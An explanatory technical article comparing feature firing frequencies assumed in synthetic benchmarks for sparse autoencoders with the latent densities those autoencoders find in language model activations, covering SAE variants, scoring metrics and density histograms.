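# Feature frequency and sparsity in synthetic data and in language model activations

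## What does it mean to measure how often a feature fires?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a long list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, train sparse autoencoders on language models hoping that each direction will stand for one recognisable property of the text, such as "this is French" or "this mentions a dog". Two basic statistics of such a decomposition are how often each property appears and how many appear at once.

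Nobody has a complete list of the properties a language model represents, so researchers cannot check the features an autoencoder finds against a correct answer. They usually turn to synthetic data instead. They build artificial activations from directions they choose, train an autoencoder on them, and check whether it recovers those directions. They must also choose how often each direction appears, and these frequencies may not match those in a language model.

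### Features, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token at each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has roughly two thousand entries.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of what these vectors contain. The researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, but acknowledge that the word is hard to define. A feature might be any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote its own neuron. They tentatively prefer the last definition. For measurement, it is enough to treat a feature as a direction that represents one property. Experimenters know this direction in synthetic data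 because they put it there, but can only hypothesize it in a language model.

If several features are active at once, their directions add up:

x = Σ cᵢdᵢ, summed over the active features

Here x is the activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and cᵢ is the strength with which it fires. The activation for a French sentence about a dog might be 3 times the "French" direction plus 1 times the "dog" direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models work this way. Synthetic data works this way by construction. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, generates activations using the same sum plus a constant offset. It fixes a set of unit-length directions, gives each a firing probability pᵢ, draws at random which features fire and how strongly, and adds up the scaled directions and the offset.

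A space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues argue that sparsity makes the interference tolerable, since features rarely interfere with each other if each one rarely fires.

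*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works this out for the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and fires independently with probability p. The first contributes +1 to a single number and the second contributes −1. A nonlinear readout takes a positive number to mean the first feature and a negative number to mean the second. It fails only when both fire and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². It recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout recovers half for any p. Firing frequency therefore helps explain why superposition works at all, even without an autoencoder.

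### The firing matrix

Suppose we record which features fire in a table. Each row is one sample (for a language model, one token), each column is one feature, and an entry is 1 if the feature is active on that sample and 0 otherwise. The average of a column estimates that feature's firing probability. The sum of a row is the number of features active on that sample, called L0 after the "norm" that counts nonzero entries.

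Here are two datasets of five samples and five features. In dataset A every feature is equally common:

| Dataset A | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | d₄ | d₅ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sample 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sample 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sample 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sample 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

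In dataset B two features do most of the firing:

| Dataset B | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | d₄ | d₅ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sample 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sample 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sample 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sample 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |

Every row in both tables sums to 2, so every sample has an L0 of 2, and L0 can't be used to distinguish the datasets. The column averages are all equal in dataset A but differ by up to a factor of four in dataset B. The average L0 equals the sum of all the firing probabilities, because both are the number of ones in the matrix divided by the number of samples. The average L0 therefore determines the sum of the probabilities but not how that sum is divided among the features. The SynthSAEBench data, for example, have 16,384 features and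 an average L0 of 34. Giving every feature the same firing probability of about 0.2% would produce the same average as the unequal probabilities that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose.

The column averages also do not record which features fire together, although a "golden retriever" feature should fire only where "dog" does. The matrix as a whole omits the strengths cᵢ. Measuring how often a rare feature fires also takes many tokens. If a feature fires on one token in a million, independently of what came before, a record of 100,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of missing it, and in ten million tokens it will fire only about ten times.

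### Sparse autoencoders and their selection rules

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of numbers f, one for each hidden unit, or latent. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Wf + b′

Training sets the matrices E and W and the offsets b and b′ by minimising the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between x and x̂, while a further rule keeps f sparse. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Each column of W is one latent's direction, and a latent is active on a sample if its entry in f is above zero. Older sparse coding methods search for the best sparse list separately for every input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that this search does not scale to modern language models, whereas an encoder produces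 a sparse list in one pass.

The experimenter chooses the number of latents, which need not equal the number of features. Shi and colleagues cite an autoencoder with 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only about 12 million latents were live.

Variants of the sparse autoencoder differ mainly in the rule that keeps f sparse.

In a sparse autoencoder trained with L1, the encoder sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function), and training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the remaining values. Penalizing the number of active latents directly would be more natural, but that penalty's slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't optimize it. The L1 penalty also lowers the values of latents that should be active, a side effect known as shrinkage.

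A TopK encoder keeps the k largest values on each sample and discards the rest, so L0 is the same for simple and complicated inputs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) is the usual reference for this variant.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per sample. In a batch of n samples, it keeps the n × k largest values, so k is the average number of active latents per sample. In the paper's measurements, some samples used one latent and others more than 80. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so an input's active latents no longer depend on the other inputs in its batch.

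**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and all others become zero. Training penalizes L0 directly, using an approximate gradient, and experimenters have to tune the penalty's weight to get the sparsity they want.

In a **Matryoshka** SAE, the latents have an order. Training requires each of several prefixes, from the first few latents up to the full set, to reconstruct the activation by itself. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. This nesting encourages common, general features to occupy the early positions. It is combined with a separate selection rule, usually BatchTopK.

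The **Matching Pursuit** variant has no separate encoder and picks latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder until it has made k choices. Each choice therefore depends on the earlier ones.

The density of a latent is the share of samples on which it is active, so it depends heavily on the rule that decides which latents are active. Suppose, for example, that three latents have raw values 5, 4 and 1 on one sample, and 2, 0.5 and −1 on another.

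| Rule | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Densities of the three latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (as in L1) | 5, 4, 1 | 2, 0.5, 0 | 100%, 100%, 50% |
| TopK, k = 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| BatchTopK, k = 1 | 5, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.5, 4.5, 0.8 | 5, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 50% |

The raw values are the same in every line, but the second latent ranges from dead to always active. In practice, each variant would also learn different weights, which would add to the differences. In the firing matrix, TopK fixes the sum of each row, BatchTopK fixes the total for a batch, and the L1 and JumpReLU penalties push the total down. None of the six rules sets a column average, so how often an individual latent fires depends on the data and the training.

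### Scoring an autoencoder

Explained variance is the most common score. It is 1 minus the average squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations, so 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always returning the average activation. It can be computed from the activations and their reconstructions alone, and it works equally well on synthetic data and on language models. However, it cannot show whether the latents point in the same directions as the true features. For example, if two latents can fire at once, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can perfectly reconstruct every activation in a plane, whatever the directions of the true features.

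The other scores need ground truth. Recovery is the share of true features for which some latent points in nearly the same direction. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Shi and colleagues describe a test that sets the threshold at 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, and allows one latent to count for more than one feature. If two true features lie 60 degrees apart, a single latent halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with each, so both count as recovered.

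The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, fixes this problem. It pairs latents with true features one to one so that total similarity is highest, then averages the absolute cosine over the pairs. The halfway latent is now matched to only one of its two features. But the average covers only as many pairs as the smaller of the two lists allows, so an autoencoder with 4,096 latents could score a perfect 1 on the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench while three quarters of the features had no latent. A useless autoencoder would also score above zero. In that dataset, a planted direction has an average cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, and a latent pointing in a random direction would be about as close to its nearest feature.

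Both scores concern directions, while the F1 score measures whether a latent fires on the right samples. It treats the latent as a detector for the true feature nearest to it in direction. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires). If a feature is present on 100 of 10,000 samples and a latent fires on 150, of which 90 are correct, then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.72. Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a latent that never fired would be right on 99% of the samples.

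These scores also weight features differently. Explained variance averages over samples, so a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens hardly affects it unless it fires very strongly. Recovery counts every feature equally. An autoencoder can therefore score well on explained variance and badly on recovery just because most features are rare.

In language models, L0, latent density and the number of dead latents can still be measured without ground truth, but "dead" has no single definition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count latents that never fire on their evaluation samples. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens. Barez and colleagues suggest an activation rate below 0.01%, though the threshold depends on the setting. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would be dead by the 0.01% threshold but very probably alive by the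 10-million-token standard.

### Feature frequency and latent density

According to *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a rigorous test of feature extraction needs known ground-truth units, and the two stand-ins are synthetic activations and toy models with hand-crafted tasks. This makes frequencies hard to compare, because we know how often the features fire in synthetic data but only how often the latents fire in a language model, and the two frequencies can differ in several ways.

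The detector in the F1 example has a density of 1.5% for a feature with a frequency of 1%. An autoencoder may split one feature into several latents, which makes the data look sparser than they are. For example, a feature present on 10% of tokens might appear as four latents with densities of 2.5% each. An autoencoder may also merge features, which makes them look more common. A latent that fires for either of two independent features, each with a frequency of 5%, has a density of 9.75%. In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's function. If a "golden retriever" latent also supplies the "dog" direction, the "dog" latent may not fire on golden retrievers, and its density then falls below the true frequency of dogs. Even a perfect match between density and frequency is weak evidence that a latent detects the feature, because the latent may fire on entirely different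 samples.

We cannot correct for these errors in a language model because we do not know its features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise acknowledge that they do not know how many features to plant in their benchmark, or how strongly to correlate them, to imitate a real model.

A fairer comparison would be to train the same autoencoder variant, at the same L0, on synthetic activations and on language model activations, and then compare the latent densities. A clear mismatch would count against the synthetic data if the two autoencoders were otherwise comparable. A match would be weaker evidence than it looks, because splitting, merging and absorption could produce the same densities from quite different true frequencies.

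## What firing frequencies do synthetic datasets assume?

Researchers who build synthetic data choose a firing probability for each feature and decide whether one feature's firing affects another's. The simplest datasets use the same probability for all features, while the most elaborate uses a long-tailed distribution of probabilities, correlations between features and a feature hierarchy.

### Equal probabilities

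Elhage and colleagues set each feature to zero with probability S, and otherwise gave it a random value between 0 and 1. S can differ between features, but most of their experiments used the same S for all of them. Each feature then fires with probability p = 1 − S, and the average L0 for n features is n × p.

Elhage and colleagues did vary the features' importance, which is a weight on each feature's error in the training loss. In a model with 20 features and 5 dimensions, feature i had a weight of 0.7ⁱ. A higher weight doesn't make a feature appear more often, so the columns of the firing matrix still have equal averages. They were studying when a network would use superposition, and they note that identical features are much easier to reason about.

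O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, used synthetic samples with exactly K active features each. The features' strengths come from a standard normal distribution, so they can be negative. The main experiments used 16 features in 8 dimensions with K = 3, and a larger one used 1,000 features in 200 dimensions with K = 20. With N features in total, each feature fires with probability K/N, which is 19% in the small dataset and 2% in the large one.

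Fixing the number of active features makes the features slightly dependent. If one of the 16 features is active, only two of the other 15 can be, so each of those fires with probability 13% instead of 19%. The effect almost vanishes with 1,000 features. L0 is constant in such data, which matches the assumption behind a TopK autoencoder.

### Probabilities that fall with rank

Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge from 2022, was an early test of whether a sparse autoencoder could recover known features from a toy dataset. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, followed its approach and published formulas for their version. Feature j has a weight that decays exponentially with its position in the list:

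pⱼ = λʲ / Σ λᵏ

With λ = 0.99 and 512 features, the first feature has about 170 times the weight of the last. To make features fire together, Marks and colleagues also split the list into 12 groups of neighbouring features. For each sample, they pick a group at random, then pick three of its features according to their weights.

Because the features are grouped, data generated this way would have nearly constant feature probabilities, despite the exponential decay in the formula. Every group is equally likely, so only the weights within a group matter, and these differ by a factor of only 1.5 across about 43 neighbouring features.

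The published description is also inconsistent. Activating three features from one group gives an L0 of 3, but Marks and colleagues state that 36 features are active and set k to 36 in their TopK autoencoders. An L0 of 36 would require all 12 groups to contribute three features each, which would give firing probabilities of about 6% to 8%. Without the groups, the same weights and L0 would give probabilities from roughly 0.2% to 36%. The 512 features also do not divide evenly into 12 groups. Citing this dataset as a test of heavy-tailed frequencies without checking the code would be a mistake.

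O'Neill and colleagues added a Zipf version of their dataset in an appendix. They kept K fixed but weighted each feature in inverse proportion to its rank (an exponent of 1), so the first of 16 features has 16 times the weight of the last. They applied the weighting to both the chance of selecting a feature and the strength with which it fires. Common features therefore also fire more strongly, and a comparison with the uniform version can't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of strength.

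### Two datasets with the same L0

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compare two settings that differ only in the features' firing probabilities. Both settings have 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. The features fire independently, with strengths drawn from the same log-normal distribution.

In the constant setting, every feature has p = 0.00625, which gives an average L0 of 3,200 × 0.00625 = 20. In the variable setting, each feature gets its own p from a log-uniform distribution between a = 10⁻⁵·⁵ and b = 10⁻¹·², so about as many features lie between 0.0001 and 0.001 as between 0.001 and 0.01.

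The mean of a log-uniform distribution is

(b − a) / ln(b/a) = 0.0631 / 9.90 = 0.00637

so the expected L0 is 3,200 × 0.00637, or 20.4. The probabilities are themselves random draws, so the average L0 of a particular dataset will differ from this by about 0.7 in either direction.

The median firing frequency is much lower than the mean. It lies halfway along the logarithmic scale, at 10⁻³·³⁵, or about 0.00045. Roughly 77% of the features fire less often than in the constant setting, and the remaining 23% fire often enough to keep the mean the same.

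Under the same distribution, the number of features near a given p is proportional to 1/p, and each fires p times per sample on average, so the two factors cancel. The features between any two probabilities p₁ and p₂ therefore supply a share of (p₂ − p₁)/(b − a) of all firings. The most common tenth of the features have probabilities between 10⁻¹·⁶³ = 0.0234 and 0.0631, so they supply 0.0397/0.0631, or 63%, of firings. The rarer half have probabilities below 0.00045 and supply 0.7%.

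| Features, from common to rare | Range of p (log-uniform) | Share of firings (log-uniform) | Active per sample (log-uniform) | Active per sample (constant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest 10% | 0.023 to 0.063 | 63% | 12.8 | 2 |
| Next 10% | 0.0087 to 0.023 | 23% | 4.8 | 2 |
| Next 30% | 0.00045 to 0.0087 | 13% | 2.7 | 6 |
| Rarest 50% | 0.000003 to 0.00045 | 0.7% | 0.14 | 10 |

In the constant data, a typical sample contains ten features from any half of the list. In the log-uniform data, the 1,600 features in the rarer half add up to about one appearance in every seven samples. An autoencoder could ignore the rarer half and still reconstruct the data almost as well, but it would then recover at most 50% of the features.

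### The spread of L0

The two datasets also have nearly the same distribution of L0 across samples. When features fire independently, the variance of L0 is the sum of the variances of the individual features:

Var(L0) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ²

The variance of the number of active features is 20 − 0.1 = 19.9 in the constant setting and 20.4 − 0.6 = 19.7 in the log-uniform setting. The standard deviations are 4.46 and 4.44, so most samples in both datasets have between 15 and 25 active features.

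This holds whenever the largest probability is small, not only for the numbers Korznikov and colleagues chose, because the second sum, Σ pᵢ², can never exceed the largest probability times the average L0. If no feature fires on more than 6.3% of samples, the variance must be within 6.3% of the average L0. Changing the frequencies alone will therefore barely change the spread of L0 unless some features are very common.

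Dependence between features can change the spread of L0 a lot. Suppose half of all samples are "busy", with every firing probability multiplied by 1.5, and the other half are "quiet", with every probability multiplied by 0.5. In the constant setting, each feature would still fire on 0.625% of samples overall and the average L0 would still be 20. But busy samples would average 30 active features and quiet ones 10, which raises the standard deviation from 4.5 to about 11. If L0 varies widely in real activations, neither of the Korznikov datasets can reproduce that variation.

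### SynthSAEBench

Of these datasets, only Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark combines unequal frequencies with both correlation and hierarchy. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The i-th most common feature has a base probability proportional to i⁻⁰·⁵, scaled to lie between 0.4 and 0.0005. More frequent features are also slightly stronger, with average strength falling from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest.

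The program decides which features fire using a Gaussian copula, a method for correlating events without changing how often each one happens. It gives each feature a random number from a standard normal distribution, and the feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold. A feature that fires with probability 0.4 has a threshold of about 0.25, and one that fires with probability 0.0005 has a threshold of about 3.29. In the benchmark, 25 shared random factors influence all the numbers, so some pairs of features fire together more often than chance and others less often. With the published settings, the correlation between two features' random numbers is weak, typically about 0.05 in magnitude.

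The hierarchy imposes stronger constraints. It arranges 10,880 features in 128 trees, and the other 5,504 stand alone. Each tree extends three levels below its root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can fire only when its parent does. At most one of four siblings can be active on a sample, so if several would fire, the program keeps one at random.

Without a correction, these rules would make the children fire much too rarely. Suppose a parent fires on 10% of samples and each of its four children should fire on 2%. If the program sampled a child at 2% and then deleted it whenever the parent was inactive, the child would fire on only 0.2%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso divide the child's probability by the parent's, which gives 20%, and then multiply by a second factor, 1.6 in this case, to make up for competition between siblings. A child sampled at the resulting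 32% fires on about 2% of samples after both rules are applied. They describe the correction as approximate.

#### How the Zipf curve is scaled

The published average L0 of 34 does not follow directly from the stated curve. The plain formula pᵢ = 0.4 × i⁻⁰·⁵ sums to about 102 over 16,384 features. It also ends at 0.4/128 = 0.003, six times the stated minimum. The paper gives the range but no explicit formula for the scaling. If we stretch the curve linearly so that it runs exactly from 0.4 to 0.0005, we get

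pᵢ ≈ 0.4026 × i⁻⁰·⁵ − 0.0026

which sums to about 59. This is still too high, but mutual exclusion can explain the difference. Four siblings that never fire together cannot fire more often in total than their parent. The program hands out probabilities level by level, so the 128 roots get the highest ones and their 512 children the next. On the linear curve, the last root fires on 3.3% of samples, while its four children should each fire on 1.3%. That would be 5.3% in total, which is impossible.

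With this limit applied throughout the trees, the average number of active features is at most about 35, made up of 8.2 roots, at most 7.4 features on each of the three lower levels, and 4.5 features outside the trees. The true average should be close to this maximum, because the correction for sibling competition gives most active parents an active child. For the first 4,096 features on the list, the maximum is about 25. In the benchmark's online guide, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give averages of about 34 for the whole list and about 25 for the 4,096 most common features. The same calculation with the plain curve gives about 51 for the whole list, so the linear version fits much better.

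If this reconstruction is right, the frequencies in the data differ somewhat from the stated Zipf curve. The 8,192 features on the lowest level of the trees have an average base probability of 0.25%, but on average they can fire on at most 0.09% of samples. Comparisons between the benchmark and a language model should therefore use the measured firing rates instead of the base probabilities.

The hierarchy also widens the spread of L0. When a root is active, one feature from each of the three lower levels is usually active too, so features often fire in groups of four. A rough calculation gives L0 a standard deviation of about 11, compared with just under 6 if the features fired independently at the same average L0.

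### The datasets compared

The table lists the main settings of each dataset. The figures for Marks and colleagues are for the case where all 12 groups contribute, and those for SynthSAEBench are base probabilities.

| Dataset | Features | Dimensions | Frequency distribution | Rarest and commonest feature | Average L0 | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | 2 to 400 | 1 to 30 | Equal | Same for all, varied between experiments | n × p | Yes |
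| Marks and colleagues | 512 | 256 | Exponential weights within groups | About 6% and 8% | 36 | No, grouped |
| O'Neill and colleagues, uniform | 16 or 1,000 | 8 or 200 | Equal | 19% or 2% for all | Exactly 3 or 20 | Nearly |
| O'Neill and colleagues, Zipf | 16 | 8 | Weights fall as 1/rank | Weights differ by a factor of 16 | Exactly 3 | No, fixed total |
| Korznikov and colleagues, constant | 3,200 | 100 | Equal | 0.625% for all | 20 | Yes |
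| Korznikov and colleagues, variable | 3,200 | 100 | Log-uniform | 0.0003% and 6.3% | 20.4 | Yes |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | Zipf-like, exponent 0.5 | 0.05% and 40% | 34 | No |

The log-uniform dataset and SynthSAEBench are both heavy-tailed, but the log-uniform dataset includes much rarer features. The lowest base probability in SynthSAEBench is 0.0005, which is close to the log-uniform median of 0.00045, so about half of the log-uniform features are rarer than that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training on 200 million samples, in which a feature with a probability of 0.0005 fires about 100,000 times. The rarest log-uniform feature would fire only about 630 times. SynthSAEBench is therefore a weak test of whether an autoencoder can find very rare features.

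The difference is reversed among the most common features. No feature in the log-uniform data fires on more than 6.3% of samples, so a latent that matched one perfectly would not count as dense by the 10% threshold. In SynthSAEBench, about 15 features exceed 10%, whether the frequency curve is plain or linearly stretched. These are less than 0.1% of all features but account for about 2.5 of the 34 that are active on an average sample.

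Firings are also less concentrated in SynthSAEBench than in the log-uniform data. The quarter of features that fire most often accounts for about 74% of firings in SynthSAEBench (25 out of 34), compared with 92% in the log-uniform data and 25% in constant-probability data.

The distributions differ in shape as well as range. If we sort the log-uniform features from common to rare, their probabilities fall exponentially with rank, halving about every 224 places, so each tenfold band of frequency contains about 744 features. On a Zipf curve with an exponent of 0.5, each tenfold drop in probability takes a hundredfold increase in rank, so there are a few very common features and a huge number of rarer ones. The log-uniform data are therefore heavy-tailed but not Zipf-like, and are closer in form to the exponential weights that Marks and colleagues used.

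### Why researchers chose heavy tails

The general argument for sparse features comes from everyday observations about images and text. Elhage and colleagues point out that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, and that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. This is a good reason to make p small, but not to make it equal for all features. If anything, the examples suggest that p varies widely, because a horizontal edge is surely more common in images than a dog's head.

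For their Zipf curve, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite the observation that concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. Their references include Piantadosi's review of Zipf's law for words and a paper by Ayonrinde that proposes new sparse autoencoder variants. They also cite a theory by Michaud and colleagues of why larger networks perform better, in which the skills a network needs follow a power law. Neither word counts nor a theory of skills measures how often directions fire inside a language model. Decode Research's *Synthetic Data*, the documentation for the benchmark's software, goes further and presents power laws as a fact about real neural network features.

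Word counts are a poor guide to feature frequencies. Each position in a text holds exactly one token, so token frequencies add up to 1. Features that only identified the current token would therefore contribute a total of 1 to L0, however many of them there were. The other active features must represent something else, such as grammar, topic or context, and several of these can apply to the same token. There is no obvious reason for their frequencies to follow the law for word frequencies.

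The benchmark uses a Zipf exponent of 0.5, which is flatter than the exponent of about 1 in the classic law for words. With an exponent of 1 and the same maximum of 0.4, a plain Zipf curve over 16,384 features would give an average L0 of only about 4. The flatter exponent allows many more features to be active at once.

O'Neill and colleagues appeal to language models, writing that latent features in large models often follow heavy-tailed distributions, and cite two papers from 2024. But those papers are mainly about features that need more than one dimension and the geometry of hierarchical concepts. Both topics concern how features are arranged in space more than how often they fire.

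Korznikov and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They justify their log-uniform setting by citing the long-tailed activations in Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders trained on every layer of the Gemma 2 models. These measurements come from real activations, but they are of latents, so splitting, merging and absorption may have distorted them. The average L0 also doesn't determine how long the tail should be. A log-uniform range from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹ would also give 3,200 features an average L0 of about 20, but its median feature would be about 14 times rarer than the median feature in their data.

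## What firing frequencies do sparse autoencoders find in language models?

Researchers usually summarise latent densities in a histogram. They measure each latent's density over a large sample of text, take its base-10 logarithm, and plot how many latents fall into each interval. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand is at −3, and one that fires on one token in a million is at −6. Without the logarithm, almost all latents would fall into the bar nearest zero.

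### Reading a density histogram

Each frequency distribution used in synthetic data would have its own shape in such a plot. So would a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the frequencies follow a bell curve.

| Firing probabilities | Histogram on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|
| All equal to 0.00625 | A single spike at −2.2 |
| Log-uniform, as in Korznikov and colleagues' data | Flat from −5.5 to −1.2 |
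| Power law with exponent 1 | Ten times as many features with each step of 1 to the left, then a sudden stop |
| Power law with exponent 0.5 | A hundred times as many with each step of 1 to the left, then a sudden stop |
| Log-normal | A symmetrical hump |

A histogram that climbs to a peak and then declines gradually on the left therefore doesn't come from a pure power law.

Estimating the low densities on the left side of the plot takes a lot of text. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁶ fires about ten times in ten million tokens, which is enough to estimate its density to within roughly 30%. This is accurate enough for a histogram, but reducing the error to 10% takes a hundred firings, or a hundred million tokens. These figures assume that firings are independent, but in practice they come in runs. For example, a latent for Arabic script can fire on every token of an Arabic sentence. The sample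 therefore also has to cover many different documents.

In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the lowest density above zero is 10⁻⁵ and the next is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Latents that never fire have a density of zero, which has no logarithm, so researchers must leave them out or give them an arbitrary position on the logarithmic axis.

### The ultralow-density cluster

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used these histograms to judge their training runs, looking for ones that recovered many latents and reached low densities. They trained L1 autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer.

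Many of the histograms had two peaks. In one run they were near 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, though the right-hand peak may have combined two, at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Almost all the latents in the right-hand group were interpretable, but almost none in the left-hand group were. Bricken and colleagues called the left-hand group the ultralow density cluster and believed it was an artefact of training that did not reflect anything in the transformer.

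For comparison, one of their interpretable latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, so the latent fires on at most 0.16% of all tokens. This puts it near −2.8 on the histogram, more than four steps to the right of the ultralow peak.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, reports that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, repeated the experiment and found a similar cluster. The ultralow latents had nearly identical encoder directions, but their decoder directions looked random. Training again from a different random seed produced the same encoder direction. Nanda could not interpret this shared direction, and its reappearance across seeds was puzzling if the cluster was only an artefact.

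One explanation for the cluster is that these latents are dying slowly. The L1 penalty pushes a useless latent to fire less, but this push only acts when the latent fires, so the decline slows as the latent becomes rarer. Bricken and colleagues trained on batches of 8,192 vectors, so a latent with a density of 10⁻⁵ fired about once every 12 batches, while one at 10⁻⁷ fired about once every 1,200. The density of a dying latent would then depend mainly on when training stopped. Bricken and colleagues found that longer training killed more of the ultralow latents, as this explanation predicts.

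Slow dying doesn't explain the latents' shared direction, which Anthropic traced to a small number of transformer neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The autoencoder subtracts a learned offset from its input, which leaves a nearly constant value at each of these neurons. A latent whose weights on them have the opposite sign receives a constant negative contribution and is less likely to fire. The same neurons can suppress every dying latent in this way, so all their encoders turn in the same direction. This would resolve the puzzle about the seeds, because the direction would come from the transformer even though training produces the cluster.

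#### Changes to the training recipe

Bricken and colleagues already used resampling to revive dead latents. At four points in training, they reset latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. This improved the results but could not remove the ultralow cluster. The 12,500 steps contain about 102 million vectors, so a latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ would fire about ten times on average. If firings were independent, the chance that such a latent never fired in that window, and so qualified for resampling, would be only about 1 in 28,000.

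Anthropic then tried "ghost grads", an extra training signal for latents that have stopped firing. It helped a lot in one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones. The team also tried replacing the L1 penalty with one that levels off for strong activations. This gave better reconstructions at the same L0, but many more latents had high densities, some above 10%, and the latents became harder to interpret.

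TopK training removes the L1 penalty, which Anthropic blamed for latents dying before they learned a useful direction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones fail to reconstruct. Rare latents still seem to train poorly with this method. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) measured latent densities in open-source autoencoders from the earlier project and found that latents beyond about the 20,000th rank fired less often than expected from the trend among the others. He suggests that latents that fire less get fewer updates, become less useful, and so fire even less.

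### Open suites and the effect of width

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of the 27B model. Korznikov and colleagues cite the long-tailed activations of these autoencoders in support of their log-uniform data. But many different distributions are long-tailed, and they can differ in their medians and in how far their tails extend.

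*Llama Scope* (2024), a similar suite for Llama 3.1 8B, includes histograms for TopK autoencoders at layers 7, 15 and 23 with k = 50. Its developers aim for about 10% of latents to be inactive over 100,000 tokens and fewer than 2% to have a density above 0.1.

These autoencoders necessarily meet the second target. The narrower ones have 32,768 latents, 2% of which is 655. If 655 latents each fired on a tenth of all tokens, they alone would produce an L0 of about 65, but k is 50.

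The first target is more informative. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁵ has a 37% chance of staying silent for 100,000 tokens, while one at 10⁻⁴ will almost certainly fire. If 10% of latents are silent, then roughly a tenth of them have densities around or below 10⁻⁵. Applying the same test to the synthetic datasets gives:

- about 9% silent features in the log-uniform data
- virtually none in the constant-probability data
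- virtually none in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench, where the lowest base probability is 0.0005

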